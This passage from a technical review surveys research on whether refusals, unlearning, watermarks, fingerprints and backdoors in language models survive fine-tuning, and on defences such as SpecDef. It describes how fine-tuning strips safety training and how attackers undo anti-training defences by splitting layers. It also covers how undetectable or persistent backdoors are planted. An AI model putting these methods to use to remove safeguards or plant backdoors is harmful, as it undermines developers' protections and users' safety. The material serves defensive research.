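L_forget is low when the model no longer shows the unwanted knowledge, L_keep is low when the model keeps its other abilities, and λ here sets the balance between them. Finding the exact worst disturbance would be slow, so the method approximates it with a step of length ρ in the direction that increases L_forget fastest. A ρ one-tenth as large gave little protection, and one ten times as large interfered with the unlearning.

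The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after Fan and colleagues retrained the unlearned models on some of the forgotten material.

| Retraining | Ordinary unlearning | With random disturbances | With SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 35% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 58% | 41% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 59% | 55% |

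SAM delays relearning, but 60 examples undo most of its benefit. It resisted repeated training on the same 20 examples much better than training on new ones, much as Zhan and colleagues' backdoor survived repeated data and then collapsed on fresh data. The general knowledge score fell only from 44% to 42%. The comparison varies the amount of data and the number of passes but not the learning rate, which changed the ranking of defences in Rosati and colleagues' tests.

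Amplifying the weight changes from safety training may make refusals more durable without further training. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) safety-trained a Llama-2-7B model, found the six directions in which that training had changed each weight matrix most, and multiplied the change in those directions by 2.25. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the attack success rate was 7% instead of 52%, and after fine-tuning on explicitly harmful examples it was 9% instead of 63%. Fine-tuning on examples that promote obedience still raised it to 42%, compared with 84% without the amplification. When they fine-tuned the model on maths, the amplification lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

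Perin and colleagues mapped attack success around the model and found that their change had moved the model from a narrow valley to a flatter area. Stronger refusals could also explain this, because p(1 − p) shrinks as a refusal becomes more certain, which by itself flattens the surrounding area. Their experiment therefore can't show that flatness protects a refusal independently of strength. Their success with six directions doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, because strengthening refusals this way requires only that the directions affect refusals, not that they affect nothing else.

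The clearest comparison for watermarks comes from small image networks in *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image* (2023). Yu, Hong and colleagues gave a network a secret trigger as proof of ownership, with or without disturbing the weights during training. In their harshest fine-tuning test, they replaced the last layer with random weights and retrained the whole network on a tenth of the original data. One trigger then worked 57.5% of the time in the network trained with disturbances and 19.9% in the one trained without them. For another trigger, the figures were 24.2% and 12.8%, compared with about 6% in an unmarked network after the same retraining, so even the weaker mark was still detectable over many images.

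The protection lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points before the attack. Yu and colleagues didn't measure curvature. The disturbances also left the weights further from their original values, which the researchers think partly explains the improvement. For text watermarks, the nearest equivalent is OpenMarkX, which disturbs the weights in a chosen direction and likewise slows the fading without stopping it.

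Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, report that backdoors in flatter regions of an image network's loss landscape survived fine-tuning that removed ordinary backdoors. They combined flatness with another technique, so it is unclear how much flatness contributed.

Defenders can use the same relation. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) compared clean image networks with networks carrying four kinds of backdoor, and found that the backdoored ones finished training where the loss curves more sharply. They suggest this happens because a backdoored network has to fit two conflicting sets of data. Their defence retrains the network on a small clean dataset while pushing it towards regions where the loss is flatter, and uses Fisher information to protect the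 weights that matter most for ordinary images. This suppresses the backdoor even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. The defence would presumably work less well if the attacker had already placed the backdoor in a flat region.

### Would the fourth-power law hold for watermarks and backdoors?

Springer and colleagues derived the law for alignment, but little of the mathematics is specific to alignment. The derivation requires a behaviour that the model has fully learned, a few sensitive directions, and a new task whose training path starts at right angles to those directions and then bends toward them. A watermark or a backdoor could in principle meet these requirements.

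The doubtful requirement is that training starts out harmless. Training on ordinary text works against a text watermark from the first step, so the watermark's loss should initially grow as t² or faster. Clean coding data also had slightly negative compatibility with Zhan and colleagues' backdoors before training began. If these overlaps are large enough, curvature would add to the damage without being its main cause.

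The owner of a watermark, or a researcher who planted a backdoor, could test this by fine-tuning the model with plain gradient descent at a small, constant learning rate and saving it many times in the early steps. For each saved copy, they would measure how much the property's loss has risen. For a backdoor, this is the drop in the log-probability of the unwanted response to triggered inputs. For a watermark, it is the divergence between the model's predictions and those of the original marked model, counting only the choice between favoured and other tokens. Detection rates and attack success rates are unsuitable because they depend on thresholds, which can make a gradual decline look abrupt.

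On a log-log graph, the fourth-power law predicts a line with a slope of 4. Direct overlap with the sensitive directions would give a slope of 2, and a property the model had not fully learned could give a slope of 1. The test should include new data with different amounts of initial overlap, such as news and maths for a watermark on news text. If the law is general, the slope should approach 4 as the overlap approaches zero.

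Researchers would also need to measure the coupling. Springer and colleagues left it out because calculating the full curvature matrix of a large model is impractical, but the law requires only the product (∇g)g. Fan and colleagues approximate products of this kind by comparing the gradient before and after a tiny step, which takes one extra gradient calculation. A model with strong coupling, negligible initial overlap and a slope well below 4 would be evidence against the law, whether the property tested was refusal, a watermark or a backdoor.

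## How much training put the property there, and when

Other researchers try to predict whether a property will persist from the training that produced it, rather than from the curvature around the released weights. Developers pretrain a language model on trillions of tokens of text, then teach it to refuse harmful requests with a tiny fraction of that amount. One hypothesis is that the behaviour learned in pretraining remains the model's default, and that almost any later training moves the model part of the way back to it. Refusals and most watermarks would then be fragile for the same reason, because developers add both late and with little data.

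### The elasticity theorem

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity and tries to derive it from data compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it compactly, by giving short codes to likely tokens. The ideal code for a token of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this code length is the training loss on that token, so a model that fits a data set well also compresses it well.

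Suppose a model compresses three data sets together. D₁ is very large and stands for pretraining, D₂ is much smaller and stands for safety training, and D₃ is smaller still and stands for later fine-tuning. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the frequency of some answer in each set, scaled so that the average answer has a frequency of 1. The model's best prediction for that answer is the average weighted by size:

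(k x₁ + x₂ + l x₃) / (k + 1 + l), where k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

According to the theorem, when k is very large and l is close to zero, the fit to D₂ changes about k times as fast as the fit to D₁ as l grows. If pretraining used 100,000 times as much text as safety training, a little fine-tuning would disturb the fit to the safety data about 100,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, with the amount of data corresponding to stiffness. The same force stretches both springs, and the softer one stretches further.

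The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes the model compresses all the data jointly, so the order of the data sets makes no difference, although the hypothesis is about what later training does to earlier behaviour. It also assumes that the answer frequencies in every data set follow the same Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. A Pareto distribution has a minimum value, and the proof assumes that its shape parameter α is large. With α = 10 and an average of 1, the minimum is 0.9, so even the rarest answer would be almost as common as the average one, which is very unlike real text.

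There is also a problem with the direction of the effect. The theorem says that the two fits move the same way. Measure the fit to set j by the average of x_j times the logarithm of the model's prediction. At l = 0, its slope is

E[x_j x₃ / (k x₁ + x₂)] − 1/(k + 1)

Multiplying the slope for D₁ by k and adding the slope for D₂ gives E[x₃] − 1, which is zero. The slope for D₂ is therefore −k times the slope for D₁, so one fit must improve while the other gets worse. Under the theorem's assumptions, the small set's fit improves because unrelated data make the large set less dominant. The size ratio is right, but the derivation gives no reason to expect later training to restore pretrained behaviour, so that part of the hypothesis depends on experiments.

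### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues looked for two signs of elasticity. One is resistance, which means that a model moves towards its pretrained behaviour more easily than away from it. To test this, they fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three data sets and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, one pair of losses was 0.16 and 0.20, but the closest pair was 0.1719 and 0.1721. This is weak evidence of resistance, because an earlier copy's answers may be easier to predict, and a copy with more training may fit any answers better.

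Rebound means that the further fine-tuning has moved a model from its pretrained behaviour, the faster the model returns to it. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models trained on the most examples in the first stage scored highest at first, then fell fastest and ended up lower than the others. The fall then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models and in copies of TinyLlama pretrained on more text. But a model pretrained for longer might react more strongly to any new data, so the TinyLlama result could have a cause other than a pull towards pretrained behaviour.

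Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also found that models returned quickly to their earlier behavior, but the speed did not depend on how long the first stage of training had lasted. Models trained to give misaligned answers stopped giving them after a few steps on benign data, just as safety-trained models lost their safe behavior after training on unsafe answers.

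Their explanation doesn't require any memory of pretraining. The gradient for a token is p_model − p_data, the same formula that explains why ordinary text removes a watermark. Huang and colleagues treat its two parts as separate forces. The driving force comes from the new data, and the rebound force comes from the model's own current predictions, which each step pushes down. In the simplest case, with a single token and training that affects only the input it uses, the rebound force on refusals is

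−s Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ bᵢ²

Here s is the probability of a refusal, aᵢ is the share of refusals that begin with token i, and bᵢ is the corresponding share of other answers. The sum of the squared shares measures how narrow the range of openings is. For refusals, it is 1 if they all begin with the same token and 0.1 if ten openings are equally common. With s = 0.9 and ten equally common openings for the other answers, the force is −0.89 if all refusals begin with the same token and −0.08 if they have ten equally common openings.

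Huang and colleagues tested the prediction with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to deliberately varied styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster, even when compared at equal levels of safety and even when the later data were ordinary Alpaca instructions. Huang and colleagues describe these results only as consistent with the theory, because the forces are impractical to measure in a large model. The theory also assumes that fine-tuning is short enough to leave the relations between different inputs roughly unchanged.

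The curvature of the loss may have a related effect. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, on mixtures of fine-tuning data and pretraining text, then on pretraining text alone. The larger the share of fine-tuning data in the mixture, the more sharply the fine-tuning loss curved in the direction the weights moved during the second stage. Mixing in pretraining text, which developers already do to reduce forgetting, may therefore work partly by making the fine-tuning loss flatter in that direction.

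Elasticity alone also can't explain what happens when the first training is repeated. Huang and colleagues reversed the safety training until the model's score was back at its original level, then taught it safe answers again. Models with longer initial training relearned faster, even though all of them started relearning with about the same score, so their weights still differed. This comes close to the control missing when Zhang and colleagues restored refusals with a single example, and it strengthens the case that fine-tuning often displaces safety training without erasing it.

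### A direction back to earlier behaviour

Poppi and Lukas (2026) put the hypothesis in geometric terms in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*. They suggest that a large early phase of training creates a dominant region of behaviour, and that safety training moves the model only a short way out of it. They use a reversion direction, which points back towards a reference, or "witness", representing that region. They compared this direction with the drift in the model's internal representations during fine-tuning on harmless data.

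The cosine between the drift and the reversion direction was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. The square of the cosine gives the share of the drift's squared length that lies along the reversion direction, so that share rose from 18% to 42%. All 24 measurements were above the 99th percentile for random directions. This is a weak test, because training moves a model's representations in a few preferred directions. A harder test would compare the reversion direction with the direction towards another fine-tuned model.

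Poppi and Lukas found stronger evidence by blocking movement along the reversion direction, which reduced the share of harmful answers from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss of performance on the new task. This suggests that the direction helps cause the loss of safety. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because blocking did more than stop the model from returning to its earlier state. After 100 steps the cosine was −0.21, compared with 0.65 without blocking, so the model had moved somewhat away from that state, which may have contributed to the improvement.

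Poppi and Lukas limit their conclusion to the early stages of reversion in their own setup. They do not claim that their direction is the only one that matters for safety, or that they have observed the dominant region directly. The reported results also don't establish that the amount of early training creates the pull. To test that, researchers would have to vary the amount of early training and check whether the drift changed.

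Bach and colleagues measured the return by using the KL divergence to compare each fine-tuned model's output probabilities with those of its pretrained and safety-trained versions.

| Model and Dolly examples used | Divergence from pretrained version | Divergence from safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, longest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
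| Llama-3.1-8B, medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, longest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |

Training on the examples that damaged safety most also left both models closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But Llama moved only a small part of the way back and remained much closer to its safety-trained version. The data could also explain this movement without any pull toward the pretrained version. Short answers were common among the examples with the longest gradients, and if pretrained models tend to answer more briefly than chat models, training on those answers would make a chat model resemble its pretrained version. In the weights, the correlation between a gradient's length and how closely it pointed toward the pretrained version was only 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the final layer, and close to zero in the middle layers.

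### Nine billion watermarked tokens

A watermark allows a more direct test, because researchers can choose how much watermarked text a model learns from and when. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled the KGW watermark into three versions of GPT-2, a small early language model. They trained one already pretrained model on about 40 million tokens, the usual amount, and another on about 9 billion. The third started from random weights and learned language and the watermark together from about 9 billion tokens. The table shows detection rates at 1% false alarms for 1,000 continuations of web news text.

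| Later training | 40 million tokens, finished model | 9 billion tokens, finished model | 9 billion tokens, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Web text, 500 steps | 74% | 90% | 89% |
| Web text, 2,500 steps | 47% | 63% | 57% |
| Maths, 500 steps | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Maths, 2,500 steps | 48% | 81% | 91% |

Training on about 225 times as many tokens of marked text made the watermark last longer, but raised detection after the longer web training by only 16 percentage points.

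The last column is the real test of the hypothesis, because a model watermarked from the start has no unmarked state to return to. If the bulk of a model's training pulled it back to its earlier state, this watermark should have been the hardest to remove. It lasted longest when the later data were maths problems, but on web text it did slightly worse than the watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues had added to a finished model using the same number of tokens.

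Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on marked text can learn maths from unmarked text and keep the watermark elsewhere. If so, the training history protects the watermark only in contexts that the new data don't cover, because new data in the same contexts overwrite it. The evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers warn that training this way would be expensive for a large model and often wouldn't protect the watermark against long fine-tuning.

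The effect of extra training also varied between experiments. It left less of the behaviour after reversal in Ji and colleagues' tests, made no clear difference in Huang and colleagues' tests, and left more of the watermark in GPT-2. The breadth of the data may explain this. Thousands more positive film reviews could make a model's answers narrower, which strengthens the rebound force, whereas billions of tokens of marked text cover as many subjects as pretraining does. Nobody has varied the amount and breadth of the data separately across all three properties.

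### When the training happened

The timing of an example can matter even when the amount of training stays the same. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model that has a single weight, θ, and always sees the same input, in the paper that also questioned the advantage of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The loss is ½(θ − y)², and θ starts at zero. One special example has a label y of either +1 or −1, and all the others have the label 0. With a step size of η, the special example moves the weight from 0 to ηy, and each ordinary example after it multiplies the weight by 1 − η. If m ordinary examples follow, the final weight is

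θ = η(1 − η)ᵐ y

The table uses 100 steps with a step size of η = 0.1. The last column shows how many steps, at the same step size, it takes to relearn the special example, which means bringing the weight within 0.1 of the label.

| Position of the special example | Trace left in the weight | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.1 | 21 |
| 50 steps earlier | 0.0005 | 22 |
| First | 0.000003 | 22 |

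Moving the example 50 steps earlier makes its trace almost 200 times smaller. The sign of the weight still matches the label exactly, so the information survives even though it barely affects the model's output. Rosati and colleagues use the result to argue that the amount of information in the weights can't determine how long relearning takes. But in this example, the order of the examples changes the relearning time by only one step, because one recent example has the same effect as one step of relearning.

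The same model suggests why repeating the special example more times may not protect a property. After 20 repetitions in a row, the weight reaches 0.88 of the label, and after 40 it reaches 0.99. After 50 ordinary examples, the remaining traces are 0.0045 and 0.0051. Doubling the repetitions makes almost no difference because every ordinary example moves the same weight toward a different answer.

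In a larger model, later training shrinks an earlier change to the weights more in some directions than in others. Rosati and colleagues give an approximate formula in which each later step multiplies a small earlier change by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and H is the curvature of the loss on the later data. If the curvature in some direction stays at h, each step keeps a fraction 1 − ηh of the change in that direction. With a step size of 0.1, 50 steps leave 0.5% of the change when h is 1, 95% when h is 0.01, and all of it when h is zero. An early change can therefore survive a lot of later training in directions where the later loss has little or no curvature.

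They also tested the effect of training order in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They placed a fixed block of training on a target task at different points in a longer run of ordinary training, then measured how quickly the model relearned the task. Relearning tended to be faster when the block came later. When the block came near the end, relearning time dropped sharply for sorting news stories by subject, but less for a text-generation task. These results don't show how much of the behaviour was still visible at release.

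Differences in pretraining can also stay hidden until someone looks for them. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares two models that were pretrained on different curricula and then given the same fine-tuning on aligned examples. Both wrote well-aligned text when generating freely, but one gave a higher probability to misaligned answers when researchers probed for them directly.

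### Fingerprints taught by eight prompts

Li and Kim taught Llama-2-7B a fingerprint with only eight secret prompts, and it survived later training on ordinary instructions. Such training weakens refusals, even though developers put far more training into them, so the amount of training alone doesn't determine whether a property survives.

The compression argument is consistent with this if we count the data separately for each context. Suppose a certain kind of question is followed by an answer 1,000 times in pretraining text and by a refusal 100 times in safety data. Averaging the two data sets, weighted by these counts, gives a refusal a probability of 100/1,100, or about 9%. A fingerprint's key appears only in the fingerprint's few training examples, so the average gives the secret word a probability of 100%. The elasticity theorem excludes such cases because its Pareto distribution gives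 every answer a substantial probability in every data set.

However, prompts that never occur together can still share weights in a neural network. The amount of training data also can't explain why this fingerprint lasted when others with similarly small training sets faded.

The simple formula for the rebound force doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the new data uses the same input as the property. Applied to the fingerprint, it would make the wrong prediction too, since a single fixed word is the narrowest response possible. In the full version, Huang and colleagues multiply both forces by a factor that measures how much a training step on one input changes the predictions on another. They calculate this factor from the inner products of gradients, so it is a form of the gradient overlap in the one-step formula. If a step on an Alpaca instruction barely changes the response to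 the fingerprint's keys, both forces on the fingerprint are close to zero, however narrow its response is.

The amount of training helps to explain how strong a property is at release and how quickly a model relearns it after losing it. It may also explain why a model drifts towards its pretrained behaviour when the new data resemble pretraining text. Whether new data will wear the property down at all depends on how much they overlap with the contexts where it applies, not on the amount of training. A developer can protect a fingerprint by tying it to a context that later data are unlikely to include, but can't do the same for refusals, which have to be taught on the kinds of questions people really ask.

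## Blocking further training, and how the block is undone

A developer who can't keep later data from affecting a property can try to stop later training from working at all. The usual method is function-preserving rewriting, which changes the weights so that the model gives the same outputs but responds differently to further training. This is possible because many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, if a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, the pairs (2, 3) and (6, 1) both multiply it by 6.

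### A network whose gradient is always zero

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. They had in mind a customer such as a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. If the company hides a backdoor in the model, the bank might hope to disrupt it with a little further training.

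The rewriting runs three copies of the network on the same input and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote of their answers. Changing one weight in a copy, by any amount, can change only that copy's answer, and the other two outvote it. The voting unit answers 1 if at least 1.5 of the three copies answer 1, and this threshold could also be anywhere between 0 and 3 without changing a result.

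The gradient lists how the loss responds when each weight moves alone. Here it doesn't respond to any of them, so for every data set and every loss,

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · 0 = θ(old)

The rewritten network is about three times as large as the original and one layer deeper. The proof doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so the same method would preserve a watermark or trained refusals as well as a backdoor.

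But the theorem applies only if someone runs gradient descent on the weights as supplied. Anyone who inspects the network will find three identical copies of the original, and deleting two of them restores the original and its gradient. Changing the same weight in two copies at once can also change the vote. The gradient doesn't reflect this because it measures the effect of changing each weight separately.

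The proof also uses units that output only 0 or 1. Even without the extra copies, these units have zero slope almost everywhere, which is why developers train networks with smoother units. A language model's logits vary continuously. If the final unit averaged three sets of logits instead of counting votes, each weight would keep a third of its original slope and training would continue.

One of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues built can survive gradient descent without the vote. The network reads part of each input as a message with a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A valid signature activates the backdoor. Ordinary training data contain no valid signatures, so the part of the network that checks them always gives the same negative result. With suitable units, the weights in that part then have a gradient of zero,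 so training on new data does not change the backdoor. In Zhan and colleagues' coding backdoor, by contrast, the model had learned the trigger in weights that training on coding also changed.

A person who inspects the weights may still find the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors for two simple kinds of network. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect these backdoors, even with access to all the weights. They left open how far these backdoors can be made to survive gradient descent.

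### Raising the curvature

In their work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues try to make training impractically slow rather than stop it completely. Their method relies on the link between curvature and step size. In a valley of height ½hx², where h is the curvature, the slope at x is hx, so a training step with learning rate η moves the weight from x to (1 − ηh)x. If η is greater than 2/h, each step overshoots the bottom and leaves the weight further from it than before. The most sharply curved direction therefore limits the learning rate for all the weights.

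Suppose an attacker has to move a weight in a direction where the curvature is only 1, using a learning rate of 1/h, where h is the highest curvature anywhere in the model. Covering half the distance takes seven steps if h is 10, and about 693,000 steps if h is 1 million. Better algorithms reduce the number of steps, but even for Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best possible guarantee for methods that use only gradients, the guaranteed number still grows with the square root of h.

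Rosati and colleagues focused on curvature because they saw problems with two other ways to slow an attacker. A developer could look for weights from which gradient descent can't escape, but these are rare and hard to find. A developer could also move the weights far from any that would suit the attacker, but a pretrained model is usually already close to a good solution for a new task.

They prove that the loss's highest curvature has a lower limit, and that this limit rises with the largest singular value of a weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input. Their method, SpecDef, greatly increases this stretching in a few layers and adds layers that cancel it, so the outputs stay the same. The model with two weights, a and b, shows why this raises the curvature. If an attacker wants the model to return its input unchanged, ab must equal 1. With the loss ½(ab − 1)², the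 curvature for a is b². Replacing (a, b) with (a/c, cb) leaves the output unchanged but multiplies that curvature by c².

Applying SpecDef to a 20-billion-parameter model takes under 15 seconds. On Llama-3.1-8B, it changed scores on general tests by at most one percentage point. When the team tried to retrain a version of that model whose biological knowledge had been suppressed, SpecDef, applied strongly enough, made training diverge at all five learning rates. Three optimizers designed to cope with curvature also failed to overcome it. SpecDef also protected an image generator that had been trained not to produce nudity. After further training, nudity appeared in an average of 119 of 205 test images without protection, 62 with an earlier defence and none with SpecDef.

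Rosati and colleagues count divergence, which they define as a doubling of perplexity, as a success for the defence, so the attacker in these tests usually ends up with a broken model rather than a safe one. Applying the defence too weakly can even help the attacker, because it enlarges the gradients without making training diverge. With one optimizer, a moderate-strength defence cut the average number of steps needed to relearn the suppressed knowledge from 316 to 140, although the three runs varied widely.

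SpecDef also blocks every kind of training. A hospital couldn't adapt a protected model to its own records, and a developer who suspected that the model had a backdoor couldn't weaken it by training on clean data.

### The price of lifting the block

An informed attacker can spread the stretching over more layers. If one layer stretches its input by a factor of M, k layers that each stretch it by the kth root of M do the same work. Rosati and colleagues prove that, in a network with n layers, adding at most (k − 1)n simple layers is enough to reduce the largest stretch

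from M to M^(1/k)

When M is 1 million, replacing each original layer with three layers reduces the largest stretch to 100, and replacing it with six reduces it to 10. The model's size grows in proportion to k, which is the linear increase in the theorem. This favors the attacker, because a defender who squares M only doubles the number of layers the attacker needs.

The team also proves that, under standard assumptions about the data and the network's units, a rewriting can raise curvature without limit only if it changes the weight matrices. They conclude that the same attack works against any defence that relies on slowing convergence.

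Rosati and colleagues tried SpecDef on a model with 360 million parameters that would normally lose its refusals within 10 steps. With SpecDef in every layer, the attacker had to make the model about four times as large to restore training. This rose to six times as large when SpecDef was 10 times stronger, and ten times as large when it was 100 times stronger. The required size grew faster than the formula alone implies, since a hundredfold increase in strength should have raised the factor of four only to about 5.6. They explain that moderate stretches in many layers multiply together, so the attacker has to reduce each one further.

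Even so, the reported time per training step rose only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. There may also be a way around the block that takes less computation, because SpecDef doesn't hide the layers it adds, and the team acknowledges that an attacker could combine them with their neighbours. This is like deleting two of the three copies in the voting network. SpecDef could stop careless users and unskilled attackers, but it offers little protection against anyone who knows how it works.

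### Fragile properties and slow attackers

High curvature protects refusals here, but in Springer and colleagues' theory it is the reason they are fragile. The two claims are about different losses. The curvature of the property's loss determines how much damage a given movement of the weights does, while the highest curvature of the attacker's loss determines how far the weights can safely move in one step.

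Suppose the attacker needs to move one weight by 0.1. Let k be the curvature of the property's loss in that direction, and let the attacker's own loss have a curvature of 1 there and h in its steepest direction. After n steps at a learning rate of 1/h, where n is much smaller than h, the weight has moved about 0.1n/h, and the property's loss has risen by about

½ k (0.1n/h)²

If k is 100, the full movement raises the property's loss by 0.5. When h is 10, the movement is almost complete after 100 steps. When h is 1 million, 100 steps cover one ten-thousandth of the distance, and the loss rises by only 0.000000005.

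A defender therefore wants a low k and a high h, but it is hard to change one without changing the other. If a model can only refuse or comply, and refuses with probability p, then both losses have the same curvature, p(1 − p), with respect to the gap between the two logits. SpecDef can't raise h alone either, because stretching a weight matrix raises the curvature of every loss that depends on it, including the property's own loss.

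A protected model should therefore be more sensitive to small changes in some of its weights, and there is evidence of this. Rosati and colleagues tried quantization as an attack and report that it immediately destroyed the numerical stability of protected models, but people also quantize models to run them on cheaper hardware. So SpecDef makes the whole model break before an attacker can train the refusals away, rather than making the refusals sturdier.

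### Why missing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning

Rewriting a model can't restore dangerous knowledge that has been removed, so removal might seem a safer approach. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati and colleagues ask whether removal guarantees that an attacker will need many training steps.

They measure knowledge by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are independent. For filtering, they consider the information the weights carry about the removed data, and for unlearning, the information the model's internal state carries about the right answers.

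A certificate is a number B, calculated from the released model, such that an attack needs at least B steps. Function-preserving rewriting doesn't change either kind of information, so a certificate based only on information must give every rewritten version of a model the same B. But rewriting does change the speed of training. In the two-weight model, replacing (a, b) with (a/c, cb) has the same effect on gradient descent as multiplying the learning rate for a by c² and dividing the one for b by c². The certificate has to be true for the fastest version as well, so

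B ≤ the fewest steps that the attack needs on any rewritten version

This ceiling matters because the fastest version can be trained in a single step, as an example from Rosati and colleagues shows. A model multiplies its input, which is either +1 or −1, by a weight a, and the harmful task is to return the input unchanged. Developers train the model only on safe data, which affect a different weight, so a stays at zero. The output for the harmful task is therefore always zero, which gives no information about the right answer, and the weights contain no information about the harmful data. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at the start, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1 and completes the task. No certificate based on mutual information alone can therefore guarantee that an attack will take more than one step.

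Two sets of weights can give the same output but differ in whether further training works. In the model that multiplies its input by ab, the weights (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) both give an output of zero and carry no information about the answer. From (0, 1), one step of gradient descent leads to (1, 1), which solves the task. At (0, 0), both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights, although a small random nudge would normally let training proceed.

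The team found a large effect of rewriting in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They trained it to recognize two categories of news, then scrubbed that ability until its accuracy was 53%, close to chance. The scrubbed model relearned the categories in 280 steps, but a rewritten version with identical outputs needed only 25. This was a single pair of runs. Over three runs, scrubbed models took an average of 252 steps, while models that had never learned the categories took 75. Leftover knowledge can't explain why the scrubbed models were slower. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the untaught models were also much worse at recognizing other news. (The same paper's result on training order is another case in which relearning time changes while the information stays the same.)

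### The Deep Ignorance models re-analysed

Rosati and colleagues applied the argument to the models from O'Brien and colleagues, which had provided the best evidence that filtering slows relearning. They trained the strongly filtered and unfiltered models on 1,172 multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP and tested them on another 100. They repeated this with a version of the filtered model rewritten to learn faster and a version of the unfiltered model rewritten to learn more slowly. The rewriting needed no data or training and left each model's outputs unchanged. The table shows averages over three runs, except for the last column, which shows medians.

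| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The paper's introduction describes the tamper resistance of the filtered models as "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model. The main evidence is that the rewritten filtered model scored 69.3% on questions it had trained on, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. On new questions, rewriting narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14.7 points to 6. With only 100 test questions, a 6-point gap could be chance, but the test is also too small to show that the two models are equal.

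The comparison is also incomplete by the paper's own standard. If a guarantee has to hold for the fastest-learning version of a model, a fair test of filtering should compare the fastest-learning version of each model. The team sped up only the filtered model, but a suitable rewriting might also have made the unfiltered one learn faster, which would have reopened the gap between them.

The results for the slowed model are more convincing. That model took longer to reach 60% than the filtered model, even though nobody had removed anything from its training data. The number of relearning steps therefore can't show by itself that a model lacks knowledge. The paper's discussion section is worded more cautiously than its introduction and describes the result as a limit on certification, "not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering".

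Filtering may also restrict an attacker in a way that step counts don't measure. Rewriting can speed up learning, but it can't supply facts missing from both the weights and the attacker's data. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models unrelated Wikipedia articles, the models learned nothing about biological threats, so an attacker still has to find material that teaches the subject.

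That may not be a large obstacle when the material is public. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters that were trained without viral proteins. They were worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but about as good at predicting those of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing protein families restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but only about $80 in computing time for the largest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) still describes strict filtering as one of the most promising safeguards for open models, because undoing it often takes much more computation than undoing safeguards added after pretraining.

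### Certified watermarks

Some guarantees exist for limited changes to the weights. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) gives one for image networks watermarked with a secret set of trigger pictures. To test a suspect network, the owner makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise to the weights of each, and takes the median of their scores on the trigger pictures.

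The noise makes the score change gradually as the weights move. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If an attacker moves the weights by a distance of less than ε, then

median score after the change ≥ score at percentile Φ(−ε/σ) before it

When ε equals σ, that percentile is about the 16th. So if 84% of the noisy copies score above 51% before the attack, the proof guarantees that no change within distance ε, in any direction, can bring the median below 51%.

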